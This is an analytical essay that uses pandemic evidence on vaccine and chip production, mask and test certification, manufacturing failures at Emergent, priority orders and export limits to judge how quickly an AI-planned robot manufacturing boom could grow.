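Moderna published figures by quarter. BioPharma-Reporter's *Moderna Q1 reveals COVID-19 vaccine sales stats* (2021) gives those for the first quarter, Fierce Pharma's *Shipping delays, supply chain expansions ding Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine business* gives those for the second and third, and Drug Discovery and Development gives those for the last.

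| Quarter of 2021 | Doses | Doubling time implied by growth since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 102 million | |
| Second | 199 million | 3 months |
| Third | 208 million | 47 months |
| Fourth | 297 million | 6 months |

A single growth rate can be misleading, as the third quarter shows. Moderna was sending more doses abroad, which took longer, and was also extending its supply chain. BioPharma Dive reports that the company lowered its forecast for the year from between 800 million and 1 billion doses to between 700 and 800 million. Moderna (2022) then announced that it had shipped 807 million, just above the bottom of its original range. Some of the lost growth was therefore due to delayed deliveries rather than a limit on production.

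All these numbers look better than they are because production started from almost nothing. If Pfizer and BioNTech made about 50 million doses in 2020 and 3 billion in 2021, output rose 60-fold, which corresponds to a doubling every two months. But the companies had been preparing plants since the spring of 2020, and sold almost nothing until regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Much of the growth in early 2021 came from this earlier work on plants and production lines. A factory that goes from one batch a month to 30 has doubled its output almost five times, but it can't do so again without new equipment.

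Some of the growth in doses did not require more vaccine. In January 2021 the European regulator allowed doctors to take six doses from a Pfizer vial instead of five, which immediately raised the number of doses from each vial by 20 per cent. The change was very useful to patients, but it is little evidence of how fast factories can expand.

### The chip shortage

Chip factories, called fabs, make computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry calls each generation of chip technology a node and usually labels it with a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology. Phones and AI systems need the newest nodes for their main processors. Cars mostly need mature-node chips, which use technology more than ten years old and control parts such as engines, brakes and windows.

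Car makers cancelled many of their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when their plants closed and they expected a long slump. People working at home were buying laptops and other electronics, and the makers of those products took over the freed chip-making capacity. When car sales recovered later that year, the chip factories were full. Average lead times for chips rose from about 12 weeks before the pandemic to more than 26 in the first half of 2022. Estimates of how many vehicles car makers could not build in 2021 range from about 8 million to over 10 million, roughly a tenth of normal world production.

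The fabs already had little spare capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, draws on more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip maker. It reports that fabs had run at over 90 per cent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and that buyers wanted as much as 17 per cent more of the scarcest chips in 2021 than in 2019. A fab running at 90 per cent of capacity could make at most 11 per cent more, and in practice less, because its machines need regular maintenance.

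Buyers made up some of the difference from their stocks. The typical buyer had 40 days' supply of the scarcest chips in 2019 and less than five days' supply in 2021. The 35 days' supply they used up was about a tenth of a year's consumption, so it could have covered a 10 per cent shortfall for a single year. After that, a customer with three to five days' stock had to stop production if a chip plant abroad closed for two or three weeks.

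The shortage was worst for older chips. The Department's list of scarce microcontrollers, the small processors that control car parts and medical devices, covers technology from 40 to 250 nanometres. A factory built for the newest chips can't easily make these. Equipment for making older chips had been hard to get even before the pandemic, so chip makers who wanted to expand had to wait for tooling, as makers of face masks did.

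Chip makers still invested heavily. The Department cites an industry forecast of nearly $150 billion of investment in 2021. The industry had never before spent more than $115 billion in a year. The Department expected some of the new capacity to open in the second half of 2022. Most of that was probably in extensions to existing fabs, since a new fab usually takes two to three years to build and equip. Commissioning then takes months more, because many of the chips on each wafer don't work at first. The shortage eased during 2022 and 2023 because new capacity opened and people bought fewer phones and computers. Car makers had to wait longer than most other buyers.

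### Why vaccine inputs grew faster than the supply of old chips

The two industries faced very different increases in demand, and the one that faced the much larger increase met it sooner.

| | mRNA vaccines | Mature-node chips |
|---|---|---|
| Increase wanted | From almost nothing to billions of doses | As much as 17 per cent over two years |
| Cost of new capacity | About $80 million for a Lonza line making 100 million doses a year | Usually billions of dollars for a new fab |
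| Time to add capacity | 5 months for a bought factory, 8 months for new lines, about 2 years for a new factory | 2 to 3 years for a new fab, less for an extension |
| Time in production | 2 days for a batch of RNA, 60 to 110 days for a finished dose | About 3 months in the fab, then packaging and testing |

A production line for Moderna's vaccine cost little compared with the value of its output. In August 2020 the US government agreed to pay Moderna $1.53 billion for 100 million doses, a year's output from one Lonza line. At that price, sales from the first 19 days of production would have equalled the line's $80 million cost. The actual payback time was longer because revenue also had to cover materials, lipids and filling, but it was probably a matter of months.

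The world as a whole could also easily afford vaccine capacity. At Lonza's prices, enough lines for 8 billion doses a year would cost $6.4 billion, about 4 per cent of what chip makers invested in 2021. Kis and colleagues estimate $1.6 to $2.4 billion for the same number of Moderna-sized doses. Neither figure includes the filling lines, but both are small compared with the cost of the pandemic.

A vaccine line could pay for itself so quickly that it mattered little if demand might collapse after two years. Many vaccine makers also had large government orders before they knew whether their vaccine worked. A fab has to sell chips for many years to recover its cost, and a new mature-node fab would have to compete with old ones whose machines are already paid off. Most of the companies that answered the Department's questions expected the shortage to last at least another six months, which justified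 extra shifts more than starting a fab that would open in three years. Car makers had also just shown how quickly they could cancel orders. By the end of 2021, Ford and General Motors had announced partnerships with chip makers, which may have made investing in new fabs less risky.

Uncertain demand could also limit vaccine production. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, had promised 400 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine by the end of 2020 and delivered far fewer. Its head, Adar Poonawalla, at first blamed American restrictions on materials. In May 2021 he said he hadn't expanded earlier because "there were no orders". Bown and Bollyky found that the institute's imports from American suppliers had risen considerably over the six months to March 2021. This makes his second explanation more plausible, although a fire at one of the institute's buildings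 also set it back.

The time each batch occupies expensive equipment matters more for growth than total production time. A finished vaccine dose initially took 110 days, about as long as a chip, so total time can't explain why vaccine production grew faster. But a reactor can finish a batch of RNA in two days and start the next. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps and returns many times to the same kinds of machine, so making more wafers means adding many different machines at once. Short batches also help engineers learn. If they wait for each result before trying another change, they can try about 180 changes a year with a two-day process but only four with a three-month one.

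Vaccine makers could also use existing factories. Pfizer planned to free its own plants for the vaccine by having contractors make more of its existing medicines. BioNTech's Marburg factory had belonged to another drug company, and IDT Biologika, a German contractor, persuaded a customer to give up filling capacity it had booked. Although Uğur Şahin, BioNTech's co-founder, complained in January 2021 that there were no unused specialised factories to make his vaccine, some factories already in use could switch to it. Car makers did not have this option because every fab that could make their chips was already busy with other customers' orders. BioNTech's Singapore plan suggests that vaccine makers would have waited nearly as long as chip makers did if they had needed to build new factories from scratch.

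A robot boom would differ from both cases. Investors who expected robots to sell for decades would have much less reason to hesitate than chip makers did in 2021, so some of the delay in the chip industry would not recur. But a few tonnes of lipids were enough for billions of vaccine doses, whereas factories have to cut and grind the parts of every precision reducer in every robot. A 20-fold increase in reducer supply would require nearly 20 times as many hours on precision machines, unless the makers found a faster method.

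Robot makers would also compete with carmakers for microcontrollers, sensors and power chips. If a humanoid needed as many mature-node chips as a car, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about a ninth as many as the car industry uses. Robot makers could probably get them by paying more than other buyers, much as vaccine makers took over capacity from other medicines. Todd's billion robots a year would take 11 times as many as the car industry uses. Robot makers could not get that many by outbidding car companies, so they would need new fabs.

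## Certification and quality: when a finished product may be used

A factory that has its machines, materials and chips may still have to wait before anybody can use what it makes, for three reasons. An application for approval may sit in a queue until an official has time to read it. A test may need a minimum time to run, because an illness takes weeks to appear or a part takes months to wear out. The plant may also not yet be able to make the product to the required standard. Waiving a rule removes the queue and lets a firm skip the test, but then nobody learns what the test would have shown, and the waiver doesn't fix a plant that makes bad products.

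### What the American emergency rules removed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can authorise unapproved products in an emergency. In spring 2020 it also relaxed several of its ordinary rules. The dates for respirators come from ONS Voice, a nursing publication, and *Respiratory Protection in a Time of Crisis*, by Andrews, Powers and colleagues. The first date for ventilators comes from National Law Review's *FDA Eases Device Modification Rules to Expand Availability of Ventilators During COVID-19*.

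| Date in 2020 | Product | What FDA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Industrial respirators | Hospitals could use models approved for other workplaces |
| 16 March | Antibody tests | Makers could sell tests that they had checked themselves, without FDA review |
| 22 March | Ventilators | Makers could modify existing models more freely |
| 24 March | Ventilators | Makers could ask to sell new or foreign models |
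| 24 March | Imported respirators | Hospitals could use some foreign models, but not Chinese ones |
| 3 April | Chinese respirators | Hospitals could use models that met certain criteria |

The ventilator authorisation that FDA (2020) issued on 24 March waived the duty to register and the rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how a factory controls and records its work. Makers still had to declare that their machines met the relevant safety standards, supply proper instructions, report any harm to patients and record which hospitals received the machines. FDA added a model to its list only after confirming that it met the criteria. The authorisation came the day before crews started preparing General Motors' plant in Kokomo, so approval rules probably didn't delay that project much.

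The changes made a large difference for respirators. *From Scarcity to Abundance* (Joskow, 2022) estimates that industrial N95s made up about 90 per cent of American N95 sales. Hospitals couldn't normally use these for patient care because makers hadn't shown the FDA that they resisted splashes of blood. Allowing their use gave hospitals access to a supply about nine times as large as the usual medical one, although industry still needed some of it. Joskow thinks imports probably mattered even more, and that relaxing the rules raised the supply to health workers much faster than new production did. But a government can get this kind of gain only once, because it comes from goods that existing factories already make.

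New American producers of N95 respirators needed approval from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). According to NIOSH's *Respirator Approval*, a new applicant fills in a questionnaire, gets a manufacturer code, and then sends documents, fees and sample respirators. NIOSH tests the samples, reviews how the firm controls quality and visits the factory. It expects the production process to be in place before the firm applies, so a newcomer has to buy its machines before it knows whether it can sell N95s.

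Approvals in the category that includes N95s took an average of 95 days between 2012 and 2016, with a range of 22 to 189, according to CDC's *Average Number of Days for New Approvals Granted by Schedule*. Early in the pandemic, overtime and some extra staff cut the usual 60–90 days to 7–14, the director of the approval laboratory reported in a presentation for NIOSH (2021). Decisions rose from 30 a month to over 60. NIOSH's *Contact NPPTL* states that the institute was not waiving any approval requirements, but it gave priority to domestic producers. Most of the normal wait was therefore time spent in a queue, which NIOSH could shorten without lowering its standard.

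The queue grew again when new applicants came in. Roll Call reported in January 2022 that 139 new entities had sought approval in 2021, about twenty times the usual six to eight a year, while the number of decisions had only doubled. NIOSH had 35 people working full-time on approvals and a backlog of 142 applications. At its 2021 rate of 750 decisions a year, it would need a little over two months to clear the backlog.

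Some newcomers waited much longer than two months for approval. The medical device firm ivWatch applied in April 2021 and received approval in November. Some of this kind of delay comes from setting up quality management rather than from paperwork. NIOSH's *Know Before You Apply* (2023) explains that the agency often can't approve an application until the firm has a robust system for managing quality. A firm that has never made respirators may need months to develop such a system.

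The emergency speed didn't last. Respirator applications of all types took an average of 100 days in 2024, although NIOSH's *eNews* (2026) reports that streamlining and cross-training have since cut this to 65 days.

### Tests that take a minimum time

To test a respirator's filtration, NIOSH's technicians blow fine particles at each sample for ten minutes, so one machine can test ten masks in under two hours. Vaccine trials take months, and much of that time can't be cut by working faster.

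Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. They check its safety in a few dozen people, then study doses and immune responses in hundreds, and finally measure protection in thousands or tens of thousands. They usually analyse the results of one phase before paying for the next, and the whole sequence takes years.

Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped the trial phases. They injected the first volunteers on 23 April 2020 and started the large trial, which enrolled about 44,000 people, on 27 July, while they were still monitoring the early volunteers. They applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December, 137 days after the large trial began. The table gives a rough breakdown of those 137 days.

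| Part of the large trial and review | Days |
|---|---|
| Interval between the two doses | 21 |
| Safety follow-up after the second dose | about 61 |
| FDA review | 21 |
| Remainder, mostly recruiting participants | about 34 |

The FDA normally takes six to ten months to review a new vaccine, so the emergency review saved at least five months. Overlapping the phases probably saved more. But the FDA asked companies to monitor at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. This monitoring and the interval between doses took up 60 per cent of the 137 days.

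Pfizer and BioNTech also had to wait until enough participants caught the disease, and a bigger trial shortens that wait. Suppose 20,000 people who received a placebo produce 80 cases a month and the trial needs 160 cases. The wait would be two months, or one month with 40,000 people receiving a placebo. A bigger trial would not shorten a two-month safety follow-up.

The companies were already making vaccine during the trial, so until December people were waiting for the trial, not for production. After that, production determined how many people could get the vaccine.

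### Contaminated vaccine in Baltimore

The largest known failure of vaccine production during the pandemic happened at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. In May 2020 the US government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, uses company emails, audits and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Staff working for the Democratic chairs of two House committees wrote the report, and the contract they were investigating was awarded under a Republican president, but inspectors from several countries confirmed the main findings.

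FDA, Emergent and its two customers knew about the plant's problems before commercial production started. FDA inspected the plant in April 2020 and told Emergent in June that it wasn't ready for commercial production. Both customers found weak contamination controls that month. Emergent accepted their lists of corrections but began making commercial batches in late July, before it had finished the corrections. Emergent told the government that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

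Microbes contaminated seven AstraZeneca batches that October and November, and AstraZeneca's specialists partly blamed poor cleaning. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson detected a problem in a batch made the month before, and further tests showed it contained material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent was making both vaccines in the same plant, and its workers had not decontaminated or disposed of waste properly.

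After one batch was contaminated, FDA inspectors examined the plant from 12 to 20 April and wrote in *Inspectional Observations* (2021) that there was "no assurance" that other batches had escaped contamination. According to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*, the problems they listed included unsanitary conditions, poor training and a plant too small for the work. The government had already stopped AstraZeneca production there permanently and Johnson & Johnson production until further notice.

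Emergent resumed production for Johnson & Johnson on 11 August, almost four months after the halt. It made 15 more batches by February 2022, none of them usable. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis announced in August 2022 that regulators from the European Union, Canada and South Africa had also found that the plant didn't meet their standards. The table combines figures from that announcement with those in the earlier report.

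| What happened to the doses | Millions of doses |
|---|---|
| Released for use | 180 |
| Destroyed because of quality failures before the halt | 240 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Aborted or rejected after production resumed | 90 |
| Made after production resumed and found unusable later | 135 |

Only about a quarter of the 705 million doses were fit for use. The plant produced nothing usable for nearly ten months from mid-April 2021, although that month's inspection took only nine days. Waiving the inspection would not have produced more usable vaccine. New machines might not have helped much either, since an AstraZeneca representative told investigators that the plant was suitable for the work, given proper controls and training.

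Starting production early still had some benefit. If Emergent had waited to correct every fault, the 180 million good doses would have come later, or perhaps from somewhere else. But its customers would probably have lost much less vaccine if it had trained its staff properly before starting production and begun with one product.

### Masks and antibody tests admitted with fewer checks

KN95s are the Chinese equivalent of N95s, and the Chinese standard also requires at least 95 per cent filtration of particles. Soon after the FDA's authorisation of 3 April 2020, the list of permitted makers had nearly 90 names. Makers could qualify by submitting test reports, and the FDA didn't test the masks itself before listing a maker.

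NIOSH then began testing imported respirators for hospitals, employers and public bodies that had doubts about them. Andrews and colleagues report 356 tests between April and August 2020, each on at least ten respirators of the same model. About two thirds of the models were claimed to meet only the KN95 standard, and another sixth were claimed to meet both the KN95 and European standards.

| Filtration of 95 per cent or more | Up to 6 May (105 tests) | 7 May to 17 August (251 tests) | All 356 tests |
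|---|---|---|---|
| All units passed | 33% | 41% | 39% |
| Some units passed | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| No unit passed | 40% | 33% | 35% |

The worst set, which claimed to meet both standards, included a mask that stopped 92 per cent of particles and another that stopped only 5 per cent. A buyer who tested one mask from such a box would have learned little about the rest. Even a sample of ten may be too small. If one mask in ten is bad, a sample of ten has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no bad ones.

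These failure rates may not hold for all imported masks, because people may have been more likely to send in masks that looked suspicious. Roll Call cites a CDC estimate that about 60 per cent of KN95s are fake. That is close to the share of NIOSH's tests in which at least one unit failed, but a filtration test can't distinguish a counterfeit from a badly made genuine mask. A mask that filters 85 per cent of particles still protects much better than a cloth one, which may filter as little as 20 per cent, but a nurse who thinks she is wearing an N95 may take risks she would otherwise avoid.

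On 7 May 2020, FDA tightened its criteria for authorizing respirators made in China because some products were substandard. The list of authorized makers shrank from about 80 to 14, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Revises EUA Criteria for Respirators Manufactured in China* (2020). NIOSH usually had test results within 48 hours of receiving the masks, so testing each model before listing it would have delayed most models by only a few days, as long as the laboratory could keep up.

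Antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, had similar problems. Within weeks of the FDA's decision of 16 March, more than a hundred were on the American market. Researchers in San Francisco tried 12 of these tests on 108 blood samples taken before the pandemic, so any positive result had to be false. The number of false positives per test ranged from none to 17, or 16 per cent of the samples.

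A false positive rate of 16 per cent makes a test almost useless when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had it, and the test detects 45 of them. It will also wrongly flag about 150 of the other 950, so more than three quarters of the people who test positive were never infected. The FDA started requiring test makers to submit their data for review on 4 May, seven weeks after it had opened the market.

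### Would special zones remove the delay?

*AI 2027* assumes that governments waive red tape in the special zones where AI systems build robot factories. Waivers seem likely to save a lot of time on paperwork, if governments agree to them. NIOSH cut most of its queue without lowering its standard, and the FDA reviewed a vaccine in three weeks instead of many months. Robots also don't need clinical trials, and no American agency has to approve each model of industrial robot before it goes on sale. The zones might save even more time on building permits, environmental reviews and grid connections. The pandemic offers little evidence about how much, because most of the projects used existing buildings.

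Buyers still want proof of quality when the law no longer requires it. FDA had already authorised many of the imported masks when state governments, hospitals and other employers asked NIOSH to check them. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca did their own audits at Emergent and rejected batches. Insurers have a similar interest in testing, since they pay when a machine injures somebody. Private checks can be slower than official ones. Amazon sent ivWatch's mask business 42 rejections, although NIOSH lists every approved model on its website.

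A central planner that used all the robots it made would have no outside buyers or insurers to satisfy, but it would still need to know whether the robots worked. Testing many robots at once would reveal many faults quickly. If a fleet runs for a combined *N* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. Showing that the robots fail less than once in 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a thousand robots running continuously could complete in under two weeks.

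Wear is harder to test quickly. If a gearbox wears out after 5,000 hours, nobody will see it fail in normal use for about seven months, even if a million robots run day and night. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads, but parts may then fail in different ways. At the rate in *AI 2027*, a million robots a month, the zones would have made about seven million robots with the same faulty gearbox by the time the first ones failed. Replacing that many gearboxes would be very difficult if gearboxes were already the bottleneck.

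The planner might reasonably take this risk. Forethought's simplest estimate is that a robot could pay for itself in five months, in which case one that lasted seven months would still be worth making. But including the cost of new factories raises the payback time to between 15 and 19 months, and the same robot would lose money.

Poor quality also slows growth when machines make more machines. Suppose a stock of robots would double every year if everything it made were usable. If a third of its output is scrap, which was the share of AstraZeneca batches that failed at Emergent, the stock grows by two thirds a year and takes 16 months to double. If three quarters is scrap, as with Emergent's output as a whole, doubling takes about three years. Robot makers would probably do much better, because they can repair a bad robot or reuse its parts, which isn't possible with a contaminated batch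 of vaccine. They would still need time to get new plants working properly, and in a zone without inspectors, somebody else would have to notice when a plant was turning out bad robots.

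## Coordination: orders, priorities and trade barriers

Some manufacturers in 2020 had the skills, space and machines to make more masks, but no assurance that anyone would still be buying them a year later. Others expanded anyway and later lost their customers. Governments responded with guaranteed orders, grants and laws that gave urgent customers priority, and several restricted exports. *AI 2027* assigns all of this work to an AI planner, so it matters which delays came from poor coordination and which would have occurred under any management.

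### Why a firm may decide not to expand

Suppose a mask maker is considering buying a $10 million production line. The line will take six months to arrive and will then earn $4 million a year after wages and materials, so it needs two and a half years of sales to pay for itself. The owner thinks high demand has a 70 per cent chance of ending a year from now and a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years. When demand ends, the line becomes a stranded investment that earns nothing and cannot be resold. The table ignores interest.

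| | Demand lasts one year | Demand lasts five years | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line arrives at once | $6 million loss | $10 million profit | $1.2 million loss |
| Line arrives after six months | $8 million loss | $8 million profit | $3.2 million loss |
| Six-month wait, but a buyer guarantees two and a half years of orders | No profit or loss | $8 million profit | $2.4 million profit |

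Without a guarantee, a sensible owner doesn't buy the line, even though hospitals are desperate for masks. If the line arrived immediately, the owner would need at least a 38 per cent chance of lasting demand to justify ordering it. A six-month wait raises that minimum to 50 per cent, because the line misses half of the one year in which sales are certain. Long lead times therefore discourage firms from ordering, as well as delaying production when they do order.

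The guarantee in the last row is an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a set quantity at a set price whatever happens to demand. It costs the buyer nothing extra if demand lasts, but if demand collapses, the buyer must take two more years of unwanted masks or pay the firm about $8 million to be released. The average cost is $5.6 million, which a government might think cheap if a shortage would cause deaths.

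A high enough price can also persuade firms to invest. To recover $10 million in six months, the owner would have to earn five times the usual profit. Chinese makers of filter fabric could hope for that in the spring of 2020, when the fabric's price rose nearly 40-fold. Hundreds of firms entered the business.

Real mask lines could also take years to pay off. *Defense Production Act* (2020), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists five awards worth $279 million for factories to make 822 million more N95s a year. That is 34 cents of public money per mask of yearly capacity. If a maker earned ten cents a mask, which is only a guess, it would need more than three years of full production to earn that much.

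### What mask, glove and ventilator makers did

The Texan firm Prestige Ameritech expanded during the 2009 swine flu and nearly went bankrupt afterwards. Its executive vice president, Michael Bowen, described in *Congressional Subcommittee Testimony* (2020) how the company built more machines, bought an abandoned factory and tripled its workforce. Hospitals said they would stay as customers, but most went back to cheaper imports, and the firm laid off 150 people.

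In January 2020, a day after the first American COVID-19 case, Bowen wrote to health officials that the company still had four nearly new N95 production lines. The Sun Journal reports that these could have made another 1.7 million masks a week. That is about 7 million a month, when the whole country was making roughly 40 million. The government didn't take up the offer, and the company didn't restart the lines at its own expense.

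Many newcomers took the risk. DemeTech, a family firm in Miami that makes surgical sutures, spent several million dollars and could make 5 million masks a day by the autumn of 2020, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Why American mask makers are going out of business*. Armbrust, a Texan start-up, reached a million a day in about six months. In June 2021 its founder told Michigan Public that he could keep going for at most four more months. Cheap Chinese masks had returned and vaccination had reduced demand. NYPPE, a start-up with a $1 million grant from New York State, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that its equipment wasn't ready until February 2021, when the market had already changed.

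The owners who refused to invest in 2020 had judged the market correctly. In July 2021, a trade group warned that most of its members would close within weeks without government support, according to FreightWaves' *Dozens of US mask makers say they're about to shut down*. Some lasted longer, and Armbrust is still in business. But only five of more than 100 pandemic start-ups making protective equipment were still operating in April 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *PPE makers struggle with demand amid Chinese tariffs*.

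Manufacturers sometimes struggled to find buyers even when demand was strong. A year into the pandemic, DemeTech had 30 million N95s it couldn't sell while doctors and nurses were reusing theirs, according to ABI's *American Mask-Making Companies Struggling with Inflated Inventories and Selling Challenges*. Hospitals mostly buy through large purchasing groups and distributors, and after so many bad imports they had reason to be wary of an unfamiliar brand. Somebody with authority over both the factory and the hospitals could have delivered those masks in days.

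The American glove projects show that paying for a factory may not lead to production if the government doesn't also promise to buy the output. WAER's *More medical gloves are coming from China* (2023) describes three projects that had received about $290 million of public money and had made no medical gloves with it. One was a chemical plant in Virginia meant to make the synthetic rubber used in gloves. Its owner said officials had told him that his contract required him only to create capacity, not to produce anything. He needed another $60 to $70 million to finish the plant. He would then need customers for at least 40,000 tonnes of rubber a year, at a time when Chinese gloves were selling for two cents each.

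In 2021 federal agencies expected their glove projects to add about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024. In 2023 the health department expected about 2.4 billion a year by that date, roughly a seventh as many. J. D. Vance complained in *Vance Letter to HHS on PPE Shortages* (2024) that none of the companies funded to make the raw material for gloves had an operating plant. He was then an opposition senator, but WAER's reporters had found much the same.

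Ventilator makers behaved differently. GM, Ventec and Zoll started work without a government order. Michigan Public reported that the Pentagon's later emergency contract with Zoll only redirected ventilators the company had already decided to make. The firms probably felt able to go ahead because hospitals were trying to buy every ventilator they could find, and because workers assembled the machines by hand, so less special equipment would sit unused if demand fell. Even so, Zoll's chief executive, Jon Rennert, wanted a guarantee, and pointed out that aircraft makers in the Second World War had known the government would buy their planes.

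Public money changed some companies' decisions. GAO interviewed six companies that had received federal funds to expand, and five said they had expanded faster as a result. Three said they wouldn't have made the investment otherwise. Companies that have taken public money have a reason to say it helped, but their answers are believable because a short boom leaves little time to recover the cost of expanding.

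### Priority orders and public investment

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. It lets the government attach a priority rating to an order, and a supplier that can't meet all its delivery dates must fill the rated order first. The Act also provides loans, purchases and purchase commitments for firms that add capacity, and it gives competitors some protection from antitrust law if they plan together under a government agreement.

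A priority rating moves a scarce input from one customer to another without increasing the supply. Suppose a supplier makes 100 filters a week and has orders for 150, of which a vaccine maker wants 60. If the supplier shares its output in proportion to orders, the vaccine maker gets 40. A rating gives it all 60 and cuts everyone else from 60 to 40. If a second vaccine maker then places a rated order for 60, the rated orders alone exceed production, and the rating no longer determines who goes short. By the spring of 2021, all six vaccine companies in the American programme had ratings.

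Agencies used 73 ratings between March 2020 and September 2021. Most of the industry representatives GAO spoke to said the ratings sped up deliveries, and one company used a rating to get meltblown fabric on time. Some rated orders drew on factories abroad. By September 2020 FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had received 166.5 million respirators under its rated orders, the same number 3M had announced in April that it would import, mostly from its own plant in China.

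Putting vaccines first disrupted treatment for people with other illnesses. Catalent is a contract manufacturer that fills vials for many drug companies. In December 2020 it cancelled production slots for Tepezza after the government ordered it to prioritize vaccines, Fierce Pharma reported. Tepezza was the only approved treatment for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and bulging eyes. About 2,000 patients may have gone without it for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. Vaccines were probably still the better use of those slots in the winter of 2020.

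Federal officials told GAO in early 2021 that the ratings were "beginning to crowd out" producers of other life-saving medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages. Both statements can be true, since the ratings determine who goes short when demand exceeds supply.

Government investment can create new capacity, but it works slowly. The Defense Department put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects between March 2020 and September 2021. By the end of that period, 19 had reached the agreed rate of production. GAO reports that American N95 output rose from 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. Four of the funded projects supplied a little over 50 million of that increase, or about a fifth. Private investment and earlier orders must account for most of the rest.

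Some of the delay was administrative. Only three of the health department's 20 contracting officers had ever used priority ratings, and FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees. By the end of September 2020, the Defense Department had awarded $637 million of the $1.5 billion that officials planned to spend on medical production. If it had awarded all the money in March, some of the new lines could have opened as much as six months earlier, provided the machine makers could have supplied them.

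### Operation Warp Speed

The US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, relied on large advance purchases. By November 2020 the government had agreed to pay six companies about $12.8 billion for development and a first 600 million doses. It chose vaccines based on three technologies so that one scientific failure would be unlikely to ruin the programme.

The companies also manufactured at risk, making doses before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. GAO reported that by January 2021 five of the six had started large-scale manufacturing, although only two had authorisation. If Pfizer had waited for authorisation before starting its 110-day production process, its first doses would have been ready around the end of March. By then Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson had released 226 million doses in the United States.

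Not all of this time is due to the programme, because Pfizer accepted much less help than the others. The government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after authorisation and as the doses arrived. Pfizer therefore had a guaranteed buyer for a working vaccine but would bear the loss if the vaccine failed. The government paid Moderna as it reached milestones, without waiting for authorisation, and offered an extra $3 a dose if it got authorisation by the end of January.

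Moderna's authorisation came a week after Pfizer's. Pfizer, a large company with its own factories and cash, could evidently manage with a purchase commitment, while Moderna, a start-up without a commercial-scale factory, needed money in advance. Reducer makers that had to expand 20-fold for a robot boom would probably also need money in advance, since few could pay for that from profits.

Ordering from six companies was deliberately wasteful. By April 2021 three of the vaccines had authorisation, and the government expected them to provide enough doses for 287 million people by the end of May, more than the country's roughly 265 million adults. It didn't need the other three vaccines to cover every adult, but nobody could have known in 2020 which three those would be.

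### Export limits on masks and vaccine inputs

Export limits, like priority ratings, change who gets a product without increasing the supply. China stopped selling masks to foreign buyers early in the pandemic, which helped persuade DemeTech to start making them. In April 2020 FEMA restricted American exports of scarce protective equipment. That September it still had unfilled requests for 2.7 million N95s and 149 million nitrile gloves, so the restrictions hadn't ended the shortage.

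Before the pandemic, tariffs had led American hospitals to replace some Chinese supplies with goods from other countries. VoxEU's *Trump's trade policy is hampering the US fight against COVID-19* found that imports of Chinese medical products subject to the 2018 tariffs fell by 16 per cent between 2017 and 2019, while imports of the same products from other countries rose by 23 per cent.

Export limits can also lead to excess capacity later. Countries that couldn't import masks built their own production lines, and many of these lost their customers once trade resumed. American makers still want protection from imports, and *Trump Tariff Plan Would Close The Back Door For Chinese PPE* (Borneman, 2026) reports that they welcome new tariffs.

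The United States never formally banned exports of vaccine materials, but its priority ratings could have a similar effect. A lawyer for Operation Warp Speed told DVIDS, a military news service, that companies could use the ratings only for US government orders. An American supplier of filters or reactor bags therefore had to fill those orders before any from India. In April 2021 Poonawalla of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. Later that month the US government agreed to send India filters it had ordered for its own vaccine production.

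It is hard to say how much the ratings reduced India's vaccine production. The diverted filters suggest that at least one shortage was real. The institute's rising imports don't rule out a shortage, since a factory that doubles its production also needs twice as many filters. The ratings probably delayed some batches, but Poonawalla's later explanation, a lack of orders, fits the investment example better. India then held back vaccine exports for much of 2021, and poorer countries that relied on the institute had to wait.

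### Could a central planner remove these delays?

A planner that owned the factories and used their output could ignore the question of who loses money if demand collapses, which stopped many mask makers. It could have restarted Prestige Ameritech's four lines in January 2020 and sent DemeTech's unsold masks to hospitals. The machines would still be wasted if the planner misjudged demand, but it wouldn't wait for a guarantee before ordering them. In a robot boom it would also know its own plans, so demand would be much easier to predict than in an epidemic, though a change in the robot's design could still make a reducer line useless.

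Shared information helped in the pandemic too. Government experts worked with all six American vaccine companies to list the critical supplies the companies had in common, much as consultants in Britain combined the parts lists of rival ventilators. No company could have drawn up this list alone, because each knew only its own needs. FEMA's agreement letting competing suppliers of medical goods plan together didn't start until August 2020, but a planner could have done the same work in March.

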